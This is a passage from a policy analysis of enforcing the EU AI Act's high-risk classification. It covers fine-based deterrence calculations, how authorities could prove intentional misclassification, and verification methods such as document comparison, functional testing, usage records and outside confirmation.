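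The starting point for L is the maximum fine. Under Article 99 in Osborne Clarke's text, a provider that fails to meet its duties for a high-risk system faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore faces at most €30 million:

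40,400 ÷ 30,000,000 = 0.13%

A small firm with a turnover of €5 million faces at most €150,000:

40,400 ÷ 150,000 = 27%

At these maximums, the large company loses on average if its chance of punishment is above about 1 in 740, while the small firm loses on average only if its chance is above 1 in 4.

| Company | Turnover | Maximum fine | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | €1 million | €30,000 | 135% |
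| Small | €5 million | €150,000 | 27% |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €3 million | 1.3% |
| Large | €200 million | €15 million | 0.27% |
| Large | €1 billion | €30 million | 0.13% |

A figure above 100% means the largest possible fine is smaller than the compliance cost, so the fine could not deter the company even if detection were certain. With C at €40,400, this applies to any small company with a turnover below about €1.35 million. This happens because the fine shrinks with turnover, while the compliance cost, as Mills notes, is largely the same for companies of any size.

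The 2026 amendments weakened the deterrent for small mid-caps by extending the "whichever is lower" rule to them. These are companies with 250 to 749 employees and, according to the Council of the European Union, a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The mid-cap in the table would previously have faced a maximum fine of €15 million, five times the new maximum. There is a good reason for lower limits, since a €15 million fine could bankrupt a small company over one mistake.

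### Why real fines will be lower

The maximum fine is for the worst cases. Article 99 requires authorities to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much harm they suffered. They must also consider whether the provider acted intentionally or negligently, whether it reported the problem itself and whether it cooperated. Fines must be proportionate, and countries must consider smaller companies' economic viability.

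Nobody knows how large the reduction will be, because no authority has yet fined a provider for misclassification. If fines were a tenth of the maximum, the break-even chance for the €1 billion company would rise to 1.3%. The small firm would pay €15,000, less than half of what it had saved.

Authorities may also consider the money a provider gained or the losses it avoided, so they can start from the compliance cost it saved. But a fine equal to that saving does not deter a provider that expects to escape it most of the time. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the fine has to be 20 times the saving, or €808,000, for the expected fine to equal the saving. The law does not allow a fine that large for the small firm.

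### Delay, sales, reputation and liability

Compliance can cost a provider more than the Commission's estimate if it delays a launch. If a tool would earn €50,000 a month and the conformity assessment delays the launch by two months, C rises to €140,400 and the small firm's break-even chance rises from 27% to 94%. The lighter class can also make a product easier to sell, because the customer also avoids the deployer's duties.

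On the other hand, compliance can win customers. Mills writes that procurement teams now consider a supplier's regulatory position alongside what its product does. The Commission staff paper that the Council published cites a Cisco survey in which 96% of respondents said the benefits of investing in privacy outweighed the costs, partly because of reputation and trust. This is weak evidence about AI classification, since the respondents were security and privacy professionals, who are likely to favor such spending. But if some buyers insist on the paperwork that comes with a high-risk product, C is smaller than it looks.

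L can also exceed the fine. According to Mills, contracts increasingly include warranties about AI compliance, so a customer might sue a provider whose classification was wrong. People the tool treated unfairly might also sue, although liability law is an uncertain threat. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports that the German MEP Axel Voss considers AI liability neglected and that other MEPs want to add liability rules to the Act.

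Losing access to the market may hurt a small firm more than any fine. If the firm with a turnover of €5 million sells only one product and has to withdraw it for three months, it loses €1.25 million in revenue, more than eight times its maximum fine. But the sanction may come years after the firm saves money by misclassifying its product, and the Act gives most providers a chance to comply before an authority stops their sales.

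### What happens when an authority doubts an exemption

Article 80 sets out the procedure for a system that its provider has declared exempt under Article 6(3):

1. A market surveillance authority with "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk evaluates its classification against the exemption conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance, and may set a deadline.
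3. If customers in other countries use the system, the authority informs the Commission and the other Member States.
4. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine. If it does not correct the problem adequately, the authority must restrict the product or take it off the national market.
5. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, the provider faces a fine even if it has since complied.

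A provider that made an honest mistake and obeys the order therefore seems to avoid a fine. The text is not entirely clear, however, because the system was high-risk all along and the provider was neglecting its duties. Article 99 allows fines for this and treats intent only as a factor to consider. An authority might argue that it can fine a careless provider directly under Article 99. The provider would reply that Article 80 is more specific and would be largely pointless if authorities could ignore its conditions.

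Article 80 refers only to systems exempted under Article 6(3). If a provider claims that its tool falls outside the listed uses altogether, an authority would probably have to use Article 79, the procedure for systems that present a risk, which gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct the problem. The provider also could not rely on the more lenient wording of Article 80, so this broader claim may leave it worse off if an authority finds the product.

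Providers face a separate fine for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. That means €10 million for the €1 billion company and €50,000 for the small firm. An exemption assessment that misdescribes the product can trigger this fine only after the provider sends it to an authority that asked for it.

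A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. The AI Office can recover the full cost of its supervision from a provider that broke the rules. It can also fine a provider that defies its decisions up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day. For the company with €1 billion in annual turnover, that is about €137,000 a day. The AI Office may instead accept binding commitments and close the case, which reduces the provider's expected loss.

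### What a defensible argument is worth

Because intent matters so much under Article 80, it helps to split p into two parts. Let d be the chance that an authority examines the system and finds it high-risk, and s the chance that it then proves an intention to circumvent the rules. F is the fine, and K is what the provider pays however honest it was, mainly the cost of complying late. The expected loss is:

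d × (s × F + K)

Suppose two companies, each with a turnover of €1 billion, misclassify similar tools. For both, d is 1%, F is €3 million and K is €40,400. One has careless emails on file, so s is 50%. The other has a memo from a law firm explaining why its tool performs only a preparatory task, so s is 5%.

| | Saving | Expected loss | Break-even value of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless emails | €40,400 | €15,404 | 2.6% |
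| Reasoned memo | €40,400 | €1,904 | 21% |

The memo reduces the expected loss by almost 90% and does not change the saving. If the memo removed the risk of a fine altogether, the break-even chance would be 100%, because at worst the company would pay later what it should have paid at the start. An order to comply is therefore a weak deterrent unless the provider also loses sales or customers as a result.

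Such a memo can be written in good faith. The rules are unclear in places, and the law should encourage companies to ask a lawyer before they classify a product. But an authority often cannot tell whether the lawyer was looking for the right classification or for support for one the company had already chosen.

The Commission can make these memos less valuable by clarifying its guidelines. Authorities have to base their evaluations on the guidelines, so a provider would struggle to defend a reading that contradicts one of the examples in them. But a generous example would help providers. If the final text keeps the exemption for the exam-cheating system, any provider of similar software would have a respectable argument that its own system is exempt.

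### How an authority could prove intent

To prove circumvention, an authority has to show that the provider's wording was wrong and why the provider chose it. Most of the evidence would have to come from the provider's own records.

| Record | What would suggest circumvention | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of the exemption assessment | "Ranks" became "organises" after a warning about the high-risk class, with no change to the software | The first draft described a feature the company then removed |
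| Internal emails | Staff discuss new wording as a way to avoid the conformity assessment | Staff asked what the rules meant and followed the answer |
| Sales records | Salespeople kept promising ranking after the company had declared that the tool did none | One salesperson exaggerated |

Emails come closest to showing motive. Sales records are better at showing that managers knew what customers were buying, which makes an honest misreading harder to believe.

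Authorities can demand documents and inspect premises under general EU product law, and the AI Office can order a company to keep all relevant data and documents. The AI Act gives national authorities access to training data and, as a last resort, source code, but only for high-risk systems. A provider that disputes a high-risk classification might argue that authorities do not have this access yet.

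Even a thorough search can fail to establish intent. Managers may have settled the wording in a conversation, legal advice may be confidential, and staff may have deleted old emails before anyone ordered the company to keep them. The ICO had every version of Snap's assessment and still accepted the company's explanation. Volkswagen's intent is beyond doubt largely because it pleaded guilty. An employee who was present may be the only source on what managers said, and the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches.

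An authority can avoid part of this problem by asking precise questions in writing. If it asks whether any screen shows applicants sorted by score, a false "no" is punishable as incorrect information, and Article 99 does not require proof of why the provider gave it. The maximum fine is lower, but the authority can prove the offence by opening the software.

### Who could carry out inspections in late 2026

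Every Member State should have named its authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight as awaiting final adoption, and warns that the Commission may start infringement proceedings against countries that do not name any authorities.

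The Future of Life Institute counted again on 17 June 2026, this time checking whether each country had designated both a market surveillance authority and the body that approves outside assessors. Nine countries had done so. Another 12, including Germany, France, Spain and Poland, had draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities. Six had neither authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. In late November, MEPs were still complaining about gaps in Austria, Belgium and Croatia.

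Other sources disagree with this count. The Institute lists Denmark as ready because of a law in force since August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, a Danish newspaper report from August 2026, says the country had not yet appointed a national supervisor. B.T. was writing as new transparency duties took effect, so it may have meant supervision of those duties. CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, a law firm's commentary, says all the Member States complied. Its total of around 2,000 probably includes many existing product and sector regulators, whether or not they are ready to inspect AI.

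A designation is also weak evidence of capacity. Ireland has 15 competent authorities, according to The Irish Times (2026). This may mean that people who know the relevant fields review hiring tools and medical software, but each authority then needs its own AI expertise or has to borrow it. According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, the Act requires countries to give their authorities adequate money and enough permanently available staff, but it doesn't set a number.

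The clearest staff figures are for the AI Office. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Uuk, summarising *New York Times* reporting, puts the office's AI safety unit at about 40. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026). These figures mainly concern the supervision of general-purpose models, so they do not show how many people could examine a hiring tool's exemption.

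Late preparation lowers p, because fewer inspectors are ready, and raises C, because the European Commission found that delays in naming authorities and finishing standards risk making compliance much more expensive. The rules for listed uses don't apply until December 2027, so authorities still have time to prepare, and their readiness in late 2026 is a poor guide to p in 2028.

The authority in any EU country where a tool is available can evaluate it and must pass its findings on, so p does not depend on the average authority. One active regulator in a large market could deter a company that sells across the EU. A provider that sells only in a country without a working authority has much less to fear.

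### How much inspection would be enough

Let r be the yearly chance that an inspection exposes a misclassified system, and n the number of years the system is on sale. The chance that this happens at least once is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 1% and the product is on sale for five years, the total chance of detection is 4.9%. At the maximum fines, and assuming the authority can prove intent, that chance is far more than enough to deter the large companies and the mid-cap. Deterring the small firm would require an r of about 6%. If inspectors missed half of the misclassified systems they examined, they would have to examine about 12% of all misclassified systems every year to reach that rate. Assuming they miss half is not especially pessimistic, given how many potential violations of the hiring law New York City's regulator missed.

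How authorities choose their cases also matters. AI Founders expects enforcement to be selective and to follow complaints. The Act lets anyone complain, and the Commission calls complaints essential to enforcement. But rejected applicants seldom know which software ranked them, so an authority that waited for complaints would probably find few misclassified hiring tools.

The model leaves out companies that obey the law without calculating the expected cost of breaking it, and there may be many of them. Most US agencies kept their stricter classifications in 2025 even though they faced no fine. Companies that do calculate it respond to the chance of inspection they expect, which an authority can raise by announcing in advance which products it will examine. If the EU database contained 200 exempted hiring tools, 20 random evaluations a year would give each provider a 41% chance of an evaluation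 within five years. Providers that claim their tools fall outside the listed uses would not be in that sample, because they do not have to register.

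## Ways to verify a classification without relying on the provider's description

Inspections deter providers from misclassifying a product only if inspectors can recognise a wrong classification. An inspector who reads only the provider's exemption assessment sees only the provider's preferred account of the product, so useful checks also use evidence from other sources.

Suppose a company sells welfare offices a "document organiser". The company writes in its purpose statement that the software files claimants' letters and forms and makes them searchable. But the start screen lists claimants under the heading "next to review". A model reads their documents and puts the claims it rates most likely to be valid at the top, while the others may wait for weeks. The company has invoked the Article 6(3) exemption for a preparatory task, but the exemption does not apply because evaluating people's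 eligibility for essential benefits is a listed use and the model profiles claimants to do it.

### Comparing everything the provider has written

An inspector can look for contradictions among the manual, the exemption assessment, the register entry and material the company wrote for other readers, such as sales pages, bids for public contracts, job advertisements and archived versions of its website. If the company denies assessing claimants but is hiring an engineer to "improve claim prioritisation", the inspector knows which feature to look for. The consistency rule in the Commission's draft guidelines gives such contradictions legal weight for broadly marketed products.

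Language models can do much of the reading. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds conflicting rules in large sets of policies. A set of 1,755 clauses contains about 1.54 million possible pairs, too many for people to compare. The system adds a sentence of context to each clause, matches it with the 25 others most likely to conflict with it, and uses a small model to discard implausible pairs. A stronger model then reads each remaining pair together with the surrounding clauses.

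The researchers planted 100 contradictions in a local government's personnel policies. The best model found 76 and raised 5 false alarms, not counting mismatched pairs that included a planted clause. It took 73 seconds to judge the 490 clause pairs passed to it. Giving a model a whole document and asking it to find every contradiction produced seven or eight false alarms for each real contradiction.

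The system was weaker at comparing separate documents, which is what a regulator most needs. Depending on the model, it found 82–94% of the contradictions within a single local-government policy but only 55–59% of those between two policies. Between a university's regulations, it found 74–83%. *LegalWiz* (2025), which used synthetic legal documents, also found contradictions between documents harder to detect than those within one. In the *CLASH* study, most of the contradictions that the best model missed were between clauses it had compared and dismissed, usually because it decided that they covered different situations. A provider would make the same argument to defend its brochure. Newer models will probably miss fewer contradictions.

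The system also found five real contradictions in unaltered policies. At the University of South Florida, for example, two policies required different forms for the same discrimination report. So the method works on more than planted errors. It also needs few resources, mostly people's time to gather documents and check the results.

The main limit of comparing a provider's documents is that they can all omit a function without contradicting each other. A system that "files documents" may also show which claims to review next, but if the company never mentions this ranking, no document will contradict the filing description. The comparison catches a provider whose sales staff and lawyers describe the system differently, but not one that has made their descriptions agree.

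Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, tested whether models can classify systems directly from their descriptions, using 339 scenarios that a language model had written from the Act's text. A fairly small model recognised 88% of the high-risk systems but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones. Judging by its other scores, it put most of the remaining minimal-risk systems in the class with transparency duties, so relatively few of them would face the strict rules. But these scenarios stated each system's purpose plainly. A model that reads only the organiser's purpose statement will probably classify the organiser as filing software.

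Models are better at answering questions about the law. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight AI assistants 110 questions about the Act, and the best assistant met about 95% of the experts' criteria. Nearly all the assistants lost marks on whether a system that structures information for a listed use is high-risk, because they answered "not necessarily" where the experts wanted a clear no. "Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer, since such a system is high-risk if it profiles people. An inspector could use these assistants to look up a rule, but would still have to establish the facts about the system.

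### Testing what the product does

A functional test needs a copy of the software as customers receive it, an ordinary user account and some invented files. To test the organiser, an inspector could write ten pairs of benefit claims. The two claims in a pair would have the same length, date and document types, but only one claimant would clearly qualify. The inspector would assign names and upload order at random.

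If the organiser sorted by name or date, the qualifying claimant would come first in about half the pairs. The chance of this happening in all ten would be:

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Such a result would be strong evidence that the software evaluates eligibility, whatever the manual calls the list. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recommend treating AI audits as statistical tests of this kind because the parts of a test correspond to legal concepts. The starting assumption, here that the list ignores eligibility, works like a legal presumption that the authority must overturn. The threshold for rejecting it determines how often the authority will wrongly accuse an honest provider.

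Functional testing also addresses much of the trade-secret objection. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least have "black-box" access, which lets them submit inputs and observe outputs without seeing the code or training data. The same test works on competing products built in different ways. Providers can still object that enough queries might let someone copy their models, so authorities should limit who runs the tests and keep the results confidential.

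The test catches omissions and false statements as well as slanted wording, but it cannot show why the company left the ranking out of the manual or whether officials follow the list. It would probably take a few days and require someone who knows benefits law.

A provider might also switch the ranking off in the account it gives the inspector. The inspector can guard against this by testing the system on a welfare office's own installation, under conditions the provider did not choose, as in on-road testing of cars.

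The inspector should record what the product does with its usual settings when nobody asks it for a ranking. Any capable assistant can rank claimants on request, so a test of capability alone would make almost every assistant high-risk, including general-purpose tools that were described honestly. The organiser ranks claimants as soon as an official logs in, while a general assistant does so only when asked.

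### Usage records and reports from customers

Usage records can show how much officials rely on the list, which a functional test cannot. The software could count how often officials open the top claim first and how long they take to reach the others. To protect privacy, the office would release only monthly totals, without names, and would withhold any total based on just a few claims.

These totals would be more informative if, in some weeks, the office showed non-emergency claims in random order. Suppose that in those weeks officials decided claims from the top half of the list in 6 days on average and claims from the bottom half in 20. Because chance alone set the order, a claim's position on the list must have caused the delay. The company would then find it hard to argue that the list has no material influence on what happens to claimants.

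Such records exist only after the product is in use, and the Act's logging duty does not apply to exempted systems. A provider may also choose to collect little data. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the risk measure that suits it. For example, a provider that assigns zero probability to any harm it has not observed has a reason to keep few records. An authority should therefore specify the counts it wants. It should also exclude totals for individual officials, or welfare staff may reasonably see the records as surveillance.

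Asking the customers is cheaper. A welfare office could explain in a short questionnaire how its staff use the list, and attach its training slides and impact assessment. The office has less reason than the seller to slant its answers, though the exemption also benefits the office by freeing it from a deployer's duties.

### Random inspection of exempted systems

In a random inspection, an authority selects systems at random from the register of exempted systems and applies the other checks to each one. This reaches products nobody has complained about, and it is the only check here that can estimate how common misclassification is. If an authority examined 40 systems and found 6 in the wrong class, it would estimate a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 30%. If it found none, the true rate could still be about 7%.

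The estimate covers only systems on the list, and a list can be incomplete when the people who run the systems compile it. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* reports that New York City agencies still decide for themselves which AI tools to report, and that the city has no complete inventory three years after state auditors first criticised its approach. An EU authority could draw a second sample from public tenders, where it might find the organiser even if the company had never registered it.

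### Confirmation by an outside body

South Korea lets a company ask the government to confirm its classification. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, puts stricter duties on "high-impact" AI. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) defines this as AI likely to significantly affect, or pose risks to, matters such as human life and physical safety.

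According to *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a guide for companies by the lawyer 이근우, a company must review for itself whether a product is high-impact before offering it. If the company is still unsure, it can apply online to the science ministry, attaching an overview of the product and a summary of the training data. The guide advises companies to allow for the wait in their launch plans, because the reply can take a considerable time and the ministry may extend the period. A free support desk gives advice but does not decide the class.

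*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, 117 of them about whether a system was high-impact. These requests for advice show that companies are uncertain, but not how reliably the ministry decides.

Confirmation works best for an honest company facing a vague rule. It does little against strategic drafting, because applying is voluntary and the ministry starts from documents the applicant wrote. If the maker of the organiser described only its filing function, the ministry could confirm the wrong class in good faith, and the company would have an official letter to show the next inspector. A confirmation should therefore list the functions it covers and lapse if the product does anything else. Asking applicants for a working login would also help.

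An outside assessor that tests the product would catch more, but the company being assessed usually pays the assessor. An assessor that often refuses approval may lose customers to one that does not. Cen and Alur distinguish auditors hired by the audited organisation from third parties it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. They note that government bodies oversee auditors in some industries and that the EU's Digital Services Act limits how many years in a row an auditor may check the same platform. An authority could go further and choose the assessor itself, then repeat some of the assessments. South Korea avoids the conflict of interest because its ministry decides, but taxpayers then bear more of the cost and applicants may have to wait.

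### Published reasons that others can challenge

Canada requires federal institutions to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. In 2024, Cen and Alur counted 51 questions in it about risk and 34 about measures to reduce risk. The answers produce a score that puts the system in one of four impact levels, and the institution publishes the results. Institutions must review their answers on a schedule and when the system changes.

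Answers to fixed questions are harder to steer than a free-text justification. An institution that uses the organiser cannot simply write about filing if the form asks what role the system plays in decisions. If a later version of the completed form gives a different answer, a reader can ask whether the software changed too. Readers can make that comparison, like the one between HHS's two entries on notices of concern, only if every old version stays online with its date.

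The institution still fills in the form itself and can slant some of the answers. A high enough score for safeguards cuts the risk score by 15%, so an institution that rates its own precautions generously can move a system at 55% from level III to level II. An institution that decides the rules do not apply to its system publishes nothing.

Publication also achieves little if nobody has to respond to objections. Route Fifty reports that New York City has no formal process for handling public concerns about AI systems, although a planned oversight office is supposed to create one. The EU could keep dated versions of each register entry and require an authority to answer any reasoned challenge within a set time. This would cost providers almost nothing, but authorities would need staff to sort serious objections from attacks by competitors.

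### Whistleblowers and public reports

An employee of the company that makes the organiser might have the draft in which "ranks claims" was changed to "organises documents", or know that inspectors receive a special account. Insiders can provide evidence of developers' intentions, which Cen and Alur point out black-box tests cannot reveal. This evidence is valuable because Article 80 makes some fines depend on intent.

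A reporting channel is cheap to run, but it works only if someone is willing to risk reporting. In a company of eight people, managers may guess who reported them even if the authority keeps the name secret. An allegation can also be mistaken or malicious, so the authority should treat it as a reason to test the product and secure the drafts rather than as proof.

A reporting channel also needs an authority that can demand answers. South Korea runs a public service for reporting harms from generative AI, such as leaks of personal data and false information about medicines. 박 (2026), in *생성형AI 위험 제보 387건...사업자 4곳 중 3곳은 '무응답'*, writes that companies did not reply to three in four of the reports the government forwarded to them. Those reports were not about risk classes, but a company has even less reason to answer a question when the answer could make it lose an exemption.

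### Which checks would expose the organiser

How to verify a classification depends on how the company behaves. If the company is careless, its brochure advertises "strongest claims first". A careful company leaves the ranking out of every document but still shows it on the screen. A deceptive company also hides the ranking from inspectors.

| Check | Careless company | Careful company | Deceptive company |
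|---|---|---|---|
| Document comparison | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Test on the company's demonstration account | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test at a welfare office | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usage records | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the office controls them |
| Confirmation based on papers | If the ministry sees the brochure | No | No |
| Published reasons | If a reader compares them with the brochure | If an official who uses the product objects | If an official who uses the product objects |
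| Whistleblower | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

An authority should send some randomly chosen products straight to a functional test, even if it has little money and otherwise tests only products whose documents look suspicious. A company that words its documents carefully would pass the document screen every time.

### False alarms and small firms

Even a good screen produces many false alarms when most providers are honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 exempted systems are in the wrong class. A screen that catches 76% of them finds 38. If it also flags 10% of the 950 correctly classified systems, it produces 95 false alarms, so only 38 of the 133 flagged systems, or 29%, are misclassified.

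A flag should therefore lead to a written question or a short test, not an order to comply. This especially protects general-purpose tools, whose documents mention so many uses that a model will easily find passages that seem to conflict.

Small firms also object to the cost. Gasiola and colleagues note that measuring the probability of harm may require a company to examine huge volumes of user data or run extensive simulations, which smaller companies find hard to afford. Usage records are also expensive if each firm has to build its own system. Functional tests are fairer because the authority can write a set of invented benefit claims once, use it to test every product for welfare offices, and ask the firm only for access. The firm would still need time to dispute a bad result. An authority that tests often should also publish its method so that a company without lawyers can run the test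 before launch.

### Changing what triggers the strict class

All these checks would be easier to use if a system's risk class did not depend on its stated purpose. A functional test can prove that the organiser ranks claimants, but the careful company will still reply that no document specifies ranking. A law could instead base the class on what the system does or how people use it.

| Trigger | When the class is known | How a provider could still steer | Main weakness |
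|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Before sale | By choosing its words | Can miss functions nobody mentions |
| Function | Before sale | By hiding the function or moving it to an add-on | Can catch general tools that nobody uses in a sensitive way |
| Actual use | After customers start | By playing down how far staff rely on the output | The provider may learn too late that it has duties |

Function alone is too broad a trigger, because software that sorts library reservations may share most of its code with software that sorts benefit claims. Nannini and colleagues observe that an AI agent's class under the EU Act depends on its field of application, not its architecture, and any function-based rule would still have to take that field into account.

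South Korea's law comes closer to classifying systems by their actual use. In the guide, 이근우 stresses that classification depends on where a company uses AI, not on its industry, so a car-parts maker that uses AI to select job applicants falls within the hiring category. Under the ministry's guideline, classification also depends on how serious the effects are, which is judged partly by how far people really intervene. Software that corrects typing errors in CVs, for example, is different from software that ranks applicants. As under the EU's draft guidelines, a human sign-off does not settle the class, and a system that offers staff only an "approve" button is evidence that their role was a formality.

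This trigger shifts the dispute to other terms. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a lawyer's warning that a lender using its own AI to assess loan applications could claim that it provides loans, not AI, and therefore has no duties under the Act. The lawyer wanted the law to rule out that reading. When staff only consult a score, someone must also establish how much it influenced the decision. The government is revising its guideline and aims to publish the new version in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

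Measured harm might seem a more objective trigger than any of these, but Gasiola and colleagues show that it depends on what one counts. If the organiser wrongly delays one claim in 10,000, the risk for each claim looks tiny. Over 50,000 claims a year, the chance of at least one wrongful delay is:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A provider would quote the first figure, and a claimants' group would quote the second. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would make selective reporting easier to spot but would not determine the system's risk class.

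The most workable change would keep the stated purpose test and add a presumption based on what the product does. If a product sold for use in a listed field scores people or puts them in order by default, the law would treat that function as part of its intended purpose, even if no document mentions it. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the product orders people only by the date of their claims. The EU already looks beyond the provider's description in its rule on components whose failure is dangerous and in its 2026 ban on intimate images.

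The careful company would lose its best argument under this presumption, while a general assistant that ranks people only on request would be unaffected. A provider could respond by making the ranking an optional feature, so the presumption should also cover features that the provider's staff switch on for customers. The presumption would not cover a welfare office that built its own ranking with a general assistant. For that case, the law would still need a trigger based on actual use, and the office would bear the duties.
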